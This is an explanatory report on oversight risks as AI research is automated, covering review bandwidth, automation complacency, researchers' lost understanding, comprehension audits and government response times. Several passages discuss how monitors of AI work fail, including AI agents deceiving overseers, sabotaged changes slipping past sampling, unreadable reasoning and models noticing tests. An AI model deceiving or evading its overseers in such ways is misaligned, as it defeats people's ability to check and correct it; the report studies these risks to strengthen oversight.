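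Automation would also leave some stages unchanged. If AI had reduced METR's 76 days of study to nothing, Anthropic's 30 days and the final week would still have taken 37 days, about a third of the original time. If research ran ten times as fast as before, those 37 days would bring about a year of progress at the old pace. Private warnings could be quicker than published ones, and IFP's proposal to let CAISI advise senior officials directly would give an American evaluator a way to warn the government privately.

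## How much AI-written research people can check

Outside evaluators see only a small part of the research at an AI company, so the company's own staff have to catch most of the faults in AI-produced work. Their ability to do this depends on their oversight bandwidth, which is how much work they can check in a given time. A company can increase this bandwidth by assigning more people to checking, giving them more hours for it, or giving them tools to check faster.

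In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because AI systems produce more code, experiments and decisions than people do. It could also narrow the gap, if researchers who no longer write code spend that time checking. People's capacity to check work only limits how much oversight is possible, and a company may check less than it could to save time or money.

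The volume of AI-written work is already large. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion code changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, about fourteen times the earlier rate.

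### Ten thousand agents and a thousand readers

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) compares how much text 10,000 AI research agents could produce with how much 1,000 researchers could read if they did nothing else.

| | AI agents | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Speed of each | 1,000 tokens a second | 250 words a minute |
| Working time | 24 hours a day | 40 hours a week |
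| Average total per day | about 860 billion tokens | about 86 million words |

Lermen rounds the totals to 10^12 for the agents and 10^8 for the people, and counts one word as one token. By this estimate, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

The speed of the agents is one of the least certain figures. Lermen takes it from an NVIDIA report on how fast its chips could run one model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Agents doing research are often much slower, because they have to wait for programs and experiments to finish. Chan, Winter and colleagues' workforce estimate is based on 500,000 tokens per run, which is only about 17 a second if each run took the full eight hours. Lermen assumes that while some agents wait, others use the computing power, and that there is enough of it for everyone's experiments. If computing power is as scarce as sceptics of an intelligence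 explosion expect, there will be less research to check as well as less progress.

How much of the text needs checking also matters. Agents write long passages of reasoning and try many things that fail, and only some of this ends up in code or conclusions that anyone relies on. But checking takes longer than reading, since a reviewer may have to run the code or work out what it should have done. The table varies these assumptions. We invented the figures of one token in a hundred needing checking and checking taking ten times as long as reading.

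| Assumptions | Output divided by what 1,000 people can check |
|---|---|
| Lermen's estimate | 10,000 |
| Ten trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's estimated total capacity | 120,000 |
| 17 tokens a second per agent | 175 |
| Only one token in 100 needs checking | 100 |
| 17 tokens a second, and one token in 100 needs checking | about 2 |
| The same, but checking takes ten times as long as reading | about 18 |

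The gap could therefore be enormous or almost nonexistent, depending on assumptions that nobody has measured well. The other inputs matter less. Frontier companies employ thousands of people, so they could supply several times as many readers, but not thousands of times as many. Counting a word as one token overstates the gap only slightly.

Growth supports the argument better than the starting figure does. Lermen assumes that the number of agents grows at the same rate as the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI found was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the number of agents would grow about 116-fold in four years, taking Lermen's ratio past a million by September 2030 and the most favourable ratio in the table from about 2 to about 200. If computing power doubled only every nine months, the growth would still be about 40-fold. A company that relied on people reading unaided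 would have to expand its reviewing staff at the same rate. It could slow the growth in agents by spending new compute on larger models or bigger experiments, but more efficient software would let the same machines run more agents.

### Code review in open-source AI projects

Frontier companies keep their code reviews private, but open-source projects publish theirs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that other contributors can review before someone merges it into the project. Each change had eight weeks to collect reviews, so that recent changes would not look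 neglected just because they were new.

| Measure | January to March 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median code submitted per regular contributor in a quarter | 6,260 lines | 17,720 lines |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no AI use detected | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, AI use detected | None detected | 1.44 |
| Merged changes with a human review, no AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% |
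| Merged changes with a human review, AI use detected | None detected | 71% |
| Merged changes with a human review, high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% |

Regular contributors submitted 183% more code. Where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use, people reviewed about the same share of changes as before but made fewer than half as many comments per line. Based on monthly totals, the average reviewed change in this group grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Comments per line therefore fell more because the changes got larger than because people made fewer comments on each one. This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over more code.

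The high-volume accounts are the 42 that each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" because such volumes suggest automation, but they did not check whether AI wrote the changes. Much of the fall in human review, from about half to 20%, comes from a change in the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, about the same as at the lowest point in early 2024. The accounts had expanded mostly in other projects, where people reviewed their changes less, and their share of all merged changes had risen from about 5% to 15%.

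The decline in comments is more robust. In the same 332 repositories, comments per line fell to 52% of their early-2024 level in changes without detected AI use and to 36% in changes with it.

But comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Reviewers may comment less because the code is better, because an AI reviewer has already caught the obvious faults, or because the extra lines are in automatically generated files that nobody needs to read. The data include only one baseline quarter, so comments may already have been declining for other reasons. The method also misses a lot of AI use. It detected AI in 17% of changes by the end, yet contributors with no detected AI use had also more than doubled their output. Open-source developers also have different incentives from staff at a frontier company.

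The steady review rate does not prove that reviewers check carefully either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a record of only acceptances and rejections cannot show whether reviewers actually checked the work or approved it without checking.

### Why attention fades

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on it, many of them inspired by aviation. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found a related automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a system or miss a problem that it fails to report. Automation bias affected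 teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants who had nothing to do except monitor an automated system detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. An AI company could recreate this condition by employing people who only review research. A researcher who directs several agents while planning the next experiment is dividing attention between tasks, which is the situation that produces complacency.

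Better AI systems make the problem worse because reviewers find fewer faults in the time they spend checking. Suppose checking a change takes ten minutes. If one change in ten has a serious fault, a reviewer who never misses anything finds one every 100 minutes. If only one in a thousand does, the same reviewer finds one about every four working weeks. Checking less is then partly sensible, since most checks find no serious fault. It becomes dangerous when the remaining faults are the most harmful ones, or when the system has been reliable only on easier work.

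Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check a modern coding agent's work. Each of 36 programmers used an agent for six short tasks. In two tasks, the code had a "silent defect", meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

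Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners succeeded 17% of the time and advanced programmers 57%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Visible failures seemed to restore attention only briefly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught one of eleven. Those eleven cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers, working on small exercises. A frontier researcher would know the code better but have far more of it to check.

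Longer work adds further problems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop looking closely at them. They also cite evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that most of the oversight research it draws on predates agents that work alone for hours, so it is still unclear how far the older findings apply to them.

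### Why people may not need to read everything

Nobody in a large organisation reads everything. The head of a laboratory with 5,000 employees relies on summaries, asks questions about the parts that seem odd, and trusts managers to do the same. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code. If these methods work, the comparison between tokens written and words read is a poor measure of safety.

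AI agents may be easier to supervise than employees. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs of their work and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. People can also check much of the work without reading it. If an agent claims to have made training 5% faster, someone can run the training and time it.

Another advantage of sampling is that the number of checks needed to find a common fault does not depend on the total amount of work. If a share *p* of changes has a fault, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one example is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits of whether researchers understand their own projects, but it also applies to checks of the work itself. The table shows how many checks give a 99% chance of finding the fault, both for a perfect reviewer and for one who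 recognises it 39% of the time, as in the programming experiment.

| Share of changes with the fault | Checks by a perfect reviewer | Checks at a 39% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 45 |
| 5% | 90 | about 230 |
| 1% | 459 | about 1,200 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | about 117,000 |

If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 full-time reviewers could do 240,000 a week, which is enough to find even the rarest fault in the table.

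AI reviewers can look at everything else. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before anyone merges it. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past skilled engineers and caused incidents on the claude.ai website.

### What sampling, summaries and AI reviewers can miss

Sampling is a good way to discover that a kind of fault exists, but it does not stop every instance. If a single sabotaged change among ten million could do serious damage, 240,000 random checks would have only a 2.4% chance of including it. A company can improve the odds by concentrating its checks on the most sensitive work, such as changes to security or to the monitoring system, but it needs a reliable way to tell which changes are sensitive. At these volumes, AI systems would probably do that sorting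 as well.

Summaries have to leave out more as output grows. At Lermen's starting ratio, a summary short enough for people to read has one 20-word sentence for every 200,000 tokens of work. At the ratio projected for 2030, the same sentence covers about 23 million tokens. The ratio alone does not rule out oversight, because a company director also reads a tiny fraction of what employees write. But employees are separate people, and some will object if a colleague's report is false, while a thousand copies of one model may all leave out the same thing.

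Adding AI reviewers helps less when they miss the same bugs. Three reviewers that each catch a third of bugs would together catch about 70% if their mistakes were independent, but three copies of one model might catch little more than one copy. Using a different model should help, although models trained on similar data in similar ways could still share some weaknesses.

Deliberate deception would be harder to deal with than shared mistakes. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and Lermen warns that future designs may make the reasoning less readable. Lermen's main point is that safety research has yet to produce a trustworthy AI overseer. An older model that people understand better may be easier to trust, but it may miss faults in the work of a more capable one.

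Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone shows it is adequate. This holds AI reviewers to a higher standard than people, since nobody has shown that human review is adequate either. For ordinary bugs, the fairer test is which combination of people and AI systems misses the fewest. The stricter standard makes more sense for deception, since people do not share whatever flaw might lead an AI system to deceive them.

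A company could avoid relying on AI reviewers by letting its agents work only as fast as people can check. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with Claude's code. A rule that people must check everything would then limit acceleration just as any other research task that resists automation would. The very large speed-ups in models of an intelligence explosion therefore require companies to stop checking most of the work by hand, and a company that stops before its competitors will gain time on them. Some researchers have already stopped reading the code. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that staff now had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had written.

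## How researchers could lose their understanding of the systems they build

A company could employ enough people to read all of its AI-written research and still not understand it. Suppose researchers ask AI agents to build a filter that removes poor-quality text from a model's training data. The agents write the filter, test it and report that the next model scores higher on benchmarks. One of the filter's rules also removes most discussions of how AI systems fail.

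The researchers might miss this because they never read the rule, in which case an hour with the code would be enough to find it. They might read the rule but not see why it matters, because they have not built a data filter in years and have lost the skill to judge the work. More reading would not help then. Or they might see that the rule is odd but find nobody who knows why it is there, because an agent added it after an experiment that no person followed. They would then have to train models with and without the rule to learn what it does.

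The agents' logs might contain the reason, but that doesn't mean anyone knows it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) calls a repository that contains an answer a resource, and argues that a group understands something only if its members can connect such resources to their own abilities. Researchers won't search the logs for the reason if they don't know that the rule exists.

Governments would be worse off too, because they learn about frontier research mostly from the people who do it. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on staff interviews as well as internal data, and a regulator or congressional committee would have to question the same people. Researchers who have not read the work can only pass on what an AI system told them about it. If they have lost the skill to judge it, an agency cannot get that skill by hiring them. If nobody knows why a company built a safeguard the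 way it did, accident investigators cannot easily tell whether other systems share the fault, so the regulator does not know what to prohibit.

### Bainbridge's account of lost skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of lost skill, considers operators in factories and aircraft who watch an automated process and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

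Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process works only by acting on it and seeing the results. The automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who supervised them, and later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they give people the least practice. In a later review that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch found the problems still unresolved.

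Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and only part of it applies to AI researchers. They rarely have to take over within seconds, so the loss of fine timing matters little. Her point about knowledge applies better, since researchers learn to judge experiments by seeing many succeed and fail. But researchers who plan experiments and study the results still get some of that feedback, even if agents write all the code. They could become poor programmers but still judge evidence well. Her point about generations may be the most worrying for AI companies, because their senior staff learned by building models themselves and new staff may never do so.

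### The experiments on programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. In the main experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

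The group with AI help scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference the paper reports as 17%. That group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because people without AI had to fix more of their own mistakes. The median participant in the group without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI.

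Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI help by how they had used it.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
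| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the table does not prove that asking for explanations improves learning. Keener learners may simply ask more questions.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. So the result may apply to experts when they work with something new, which happens often in AI research. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts rely on AI too much especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

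But the experiment lasted about an hour and measured a failure to learn, not the loss of an existing skill. Participants also had little reason to master Trio, whereas researchers at a frontier company need to know their tools. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less thought from the user, but the experiment did not test this.

Some evidence comes from other tasks. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles solved 3.42 items a minute after the help was removed, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help. The study also found that people's results with AI overstated what they could do without it, so a company could not detect a loss of skill by looking at its output. Evidence on top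 performers is thinner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of elite skill formation, found differences between cohorts that were consistent with an effect of AI-assisted practice, but could not establish that AI caused them.

### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say

Statements from inside AI companies concern the researchers in question, but they are anecdotes. Daniel Selsam, who has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, published a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* in 2026 after almost five years at OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues quote a passage in which he writes that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. Selsam admits to "barely" looking at raw code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

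These statements, together with roon's remark that OpenAI staff have one copy of Astra read what another wrote, are good evidence that some researchers leave a lot of work unread. They are weaker evidence that researchers have lost skill, since someone who stopped reading code last year may still be able to judge it. Selsam's main worry is instead that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them.

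The way the companies work also lets people approve things they do not understand. When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a piece of work, it means Claude completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a further stage the company is moving towards, in which hundreds or thousands of agents would run at once, Claude would start most of them, and people would step in only for exceptions.

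### A minimum of understanding

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that if a rule only requires a person to approve or reject an agent's work, someone who understands nothing about the work can still comply. A one-word approval is fine if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them, but it is dangerous if nobody could find the reasons.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding that a person in a given role must keep for their oversight to be meaningful. The person must be able to test whether a result is right and not merely plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop. Being good at one of these does not make up for lacking another, so a researcher who finds the strange rule in the filter but carries on training has still failed as an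 overseer.

Below the threshold, people still approve the work but cannot govern it, which Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight". To detect it, they would test staff without AI. Software engineers, for example, might have to find a planted bug or trace the cause of a past incident. They would not have to remember the exact syntax of a programming language, because the minimum includes only the skills that supervision requires. If staff fall short, an institution should change how they work with AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it.

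Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight collapses suddenly when understanding falls too low. They reason that AI hides small gaps in people's knowledge during normal work, until an unusual failure exposes them all at once. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure such a collapse or give a figure for the threshold in any job. If understanding in fact declines gradually, tests would still be useful, but somebody would have to choose the pass mark, as with a driving test.

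### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure with consequences, the comprehension audit. Independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research to check whether they understand it. Governments already test people as well as machines in some industries. Nuclear reactor operators, for instance, must hold a licence.

The auditors work inside the company for months and follow its research. They select a "contribution", such as a new dataset, a change to the training method or a finished experiment. Hundreds of agent runs may have produced it, but whoever directed the runs and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or seem to have received little attention. They study the code and records before they notify the researchers, then hold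 the meeting soon afterwards so that the researchers don't have time to cram.

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect in the depth it requires.

| Depth required | What it applies to |
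|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | The trained model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, where staff need to know no more than the rest of the industry |

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They assess what the researchers understood when they approved the work, so anything the researchers learn later to prepare for the audit does not count.

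Suppose an auditor examines the training-data filter. The researchers explain its overall design well and describe the rise in benchmark scores correctly. When the auditor asks what useful text the filter removes, they answer that it removes very little. The auditor then asks them to search the discarded pages for discussions of AI failures. They find thousands, and nobody can say which rule removed them or why the filter has that rule. The team passes on the design and the findings but fails on how the software behaves and on the reasons for its decisions. Because the filter affects everything the next model learns, the whole contribution fails.

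The researchers must stop developing the filter. The company may not release any model that depends on it or use one internally, even for testing. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline. The team has to work out what the rule did, decide whether to keep it, and show the auditors that they understand it. If they decide the rule was harmful, the company may have to retrain the model. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal. If the same unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. No individual researcher faces punishment, because fear for their jobs would give people more reason to hide what they don't know.

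The audit would reveal when people don't understand their work, but it wouldn't catch every mistake. In one of the paper's fictional cases, an engineer leaves out a strange benchmark result and cannot properly justify doing so, but still passes because they understand what happened and where the analysis is weak. A team that fully understood a dangerous filter could likewise decide to keep it.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and company staff about 150. One measure of success would be whether separate auditors agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, researchers could not tell whether the staff were well informed or the questions were too easy.

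### Objections

One objection is that people already depend on many tools they do not understand, such as compilers. But a compiler does a fixed job and has a long record of use, and some people understand it and can repair it. A training method that agents devised last week has none of these advantages. The objection would count against requiring everyone to understand everything, but Bodkin and colleagues ask only that somebody responsible understand each important part. It would become stronger if AI research systems built up a comparable record of reliability. Lin and colleagues reply that people lose their understanding of reliable systems, because rare failures give them little practice. That is true of compilers too and has done little harm there, so the reply has force mainly where a rare failure could be catastrophic.

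Another objection is that nobody has ever understood deep learning well. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they cannot tell from the code how the trained model will behave. The audits therefore require only limited understanding of model internals. But until now people have known what data they used and why they chose a method, and they could lose that knowledge. The objection does show how little the audits could guarantee, since a team might answer every question about the training method and still have built a model that deceives them.

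The most hopeful objection is that AI can explain its work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of experiments, describes one with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised later, unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. It was largest among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. AI can evidently aid learning as well as replace it, and a company that wants its staff to understand their systems could give them time to ask it questions.

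Governments could benefit in the same way. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could help members of Congress and the public understand complicated decisions by government agencies. A regulator with a good AI system might understand a company's technical records without relying so much on the company's staff.

This works only if the explanations are true, and the system giving them may be the one people need to check. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that models' written reasoning was becoming less reliable as evidence of their intentions, as Fortune (2026) reported. People can test an explanation of the filter by running the filter, but an explanation of why an agent chose one research direction over another would be much harder to test. Even a true explanation might not be enough for Lin and colleagues, who want people to be able to reconstruct the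 reasoning when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

### Whether slower automation would prevent the loss

All of these losses can happen without acceleration. Operators lost skills in the plants Bainbridge described, even though those plants were not improving themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) attributes the problem to what AI can do, because as a system takes over more of the work, its reviewers have less first-hand command of that work and are less able to notice when the system is wrong.

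Slow automation could erode researchers' skills even more than fast automation. If companies automated their research within two years, most of the people who had built models by hand would still be working there. If it took twenty years, many of them would retire, and their successors might never have trained a model without AI.

Faster progress does more harm to knowledge that goes out of date. A researcher who leaves the technical work to agents for a year is a year behind at the old pace of progress. If progress is ten times as fast, the same researcher is the equivalent of ten years behind and has to catch up while the field keeps moving. Bodkin and colleagues would give a team two months to regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves, but even two months would be a long time at that pace. Faster progress also adds to the amount of unread work and leaves less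 time to write down the reasons for a decision about a system before the next one replaces it.

A slower pace, or a waiting period before each new model joins the research, would give researchers time to study what their agents have built. But it would not require them to, and a company could use the time to have the agents build more.

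## How long governments and international talks have to decide

A government responds to faster AI research in time only if it can notice the change, decide what to do and act before its main options are gone:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < decision window

The window for a decision opens when reliable evidence first exists, even if only a company's own staff have it. The longer the evidence stays inside the company, the less time governments and negotiators have to decide.

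Suppose outsiders learn of an acceleration sixteen weeks after the models behind it exist, as happened with Anthropic's July models. A fast decision takes three weeks, about as long as the American bank rescue of 2008 took. A slow one takes a year, which is still less than the almost twenty months California took to get from its first frontier AI bill to a signed law. Acting on the decision takes another four weeks, though that figure is an assumption.

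| Case | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Window of one year | Window of three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decision | 16 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 23 weeks | 29 weeks to spare | 10 weeks late |
| Slow decision | 16 weeks | 52 weeks | 4 weeks | 72 weeks | 20 weeks late | 59 weeks late |
| Fast decision and earlier notice | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 11 weeks | 41 weeks to spare | 2 weeks to spare |

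If a government has a year to respond, the time it takes to decide matters most, because a slow decision would make it late even if it heard of the acceleration at once. The time it takes to notice matters most if the government has only three months. Noticing takes sixteen weeks, so even a government that could decide and act instantly would be three weeks late. Emergency powers or faster legislative procedures would help only if the news also arrived sooner.

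Nobody knows how long a real window would be, but the *r* model gives one illustration. If the evidence appears when software is improving twice as fast as today, the pace in the model reaches ten times today's about seven and a half months later. After sixteen weeks, when outsiders hear of the doubling, software is already improving more than three times as fast as today. By the time the fast decision takes effect, it is improving about 4.5 times as fast. The slow decision takes effect several months after the point where the model breaks down.

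Even if AI research moved ten times faster, governments would probably lose their options at different times rather than all at once. A government can order a company to stop an experiment as long as it can enforce its own laws, but it may be able to agree on limits with a rival country only while neither is far ahead.

### A century in ten years

In a paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate how short windows might affect decisions by compressing the changes of the century from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

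Kennedy would probably have responded differently to the Cuban missile crisis if he had had less time. In the first days, many of his advisers favoured air strikes on the missile sites, and he settled on a naval blockade after about five days. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

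MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about uneven acceleration, in which technology speeds up while people and institutions do not. If every process in history ran ten times as fast, including people's thoughts, events would turn out the same. To illustrate uneven acceleration, they imagine technology advancing as it did from 1925 to 2025 while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

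The missile crisis is a weaker example than it first appears. It lasted thirteen days partly because ships had to cross the Atlantic and crews had to build launch sites, and a faster pace of invention would not have sped up those things in proportion. The faster pace would mainly have brought crises closer together. On the compressed timeline, the world has more than one nuclear close call a year, so governments would have little time to learn from one before the next. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline ten months after the real crisis, and at ten times the pace, more than eight years of events would have happened in those ten months.

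MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI advisers might also help people a lot in making decisions faster, although the speed of human thought and the fixed schedules of institutions would still slow decisions. They give several reasons not to leave everything to those advisers. Some problems would arise before people had an AI system they could trust to solve them. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins. While countries don't know who will come out ahead, they have a reason to agree to share power, because it insures them against losing. A clear leader would have much less reason to share.

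Officials would also decide faster if they learned about the subject in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing the bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government, and starting early on questions that no institution handles yet, such as property claims in space or the rights of digital beings. Chan and colleagues recommend running war games that simulate an intelligence explosion and preparing emergency plans for scenarios including mass job losses and a loss of control over AI systems. They warn that legal and physical safeguards against the misuse of very advanced AI can take years to set up, so starting only once the AI exists would be too late.

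Early preparation can target the wrong thing, as California's first bill did when it defined dangerous models by their training compute. Preparations that don't depend on technical details should last longer. Trained inspectors, a working communication line between two governments, or clear legal authority to act would be useful in many scenarios, including unforeseen ones.

### How long treaties take

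A national law may not be enough if companies in other countries can carry on, and agreements between states usually take longer than laws. The table gives the dates of three treaties that controlled dangerous technologies or chemicals.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
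| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |

The starting dates are open to argument, and counting from the first warning would make every case look slower. The first date is that of the first American draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the UN General Assembly had unanimously called for such a treaty in December 1961. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came thirteen years after two chemists published the first warning. Governments had adopted a general convention on ozone in 1985, so the protocol's negotiators had an existing agreement to build on.

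Even the quickest of the three would take too long if there were only one year to act. If AI progressed at twice its old pace, it would make a little over four years' worth of progress in the 25 months the Montreal Protocol took, and at ten times the old pace it would make almost 21 years' worth.

Ratification accounts for much of the delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force only 180 days after 65 countries had ratified it, and the 65th did so in October 1996, almost four years after the signing ceremony. Negotiators of an AI agreement could require fewer ratifications, perhaps only those of the few countries with frontier AI companies. That would save time but give other countries less reason to feel bound by the agreement.

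Members of the Montreal Protocol can also tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification, through a joint decision that binds all of them after six months. An AI agreement could use the same method to update technical thresholds. However, six months is still too slow for a three-month window, and the method cannot be used until a first agreement exists.

### Agreements that took weeks

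States have acted faster when they wanted something narrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct communications link on 20 June 1963, and the link was working by 30 August, 71 days later. The memorandum did not need a US Senate vote. It limited no weapons, so neither side had to check whether the other was obeying it.

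The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took almost five years to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They began negotiating about tests in October 1958 and spent much of the time arguing about inspections. Instruments could detect most tests in the air from abroad, but a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Once the negotiators left underground tests out, they finished within days. They began their final round in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the treaty ten days later, and it entered into force in October.

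Negotiators reached agreement that quickly by accepting a narrower ban. Underground testing continued for decades, and a ban on all nuclear tests, first signed in 1996, has still not entered into force.

States can also act without a treaty. In November 1958, soon after the talks began, the three countries voluntarily stopped testing. The pause took almost no time to arrange and lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A voluntary pause of that length might be enough if the decision window is short. Each side would have to believe that the other had stopped, which would be harder to establish for research inside a data centre than it was for large nuclear explosions.

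### Where international talks stood in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to take no more than a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he proposed to the Security Council that countries agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways of evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards that those risks require.

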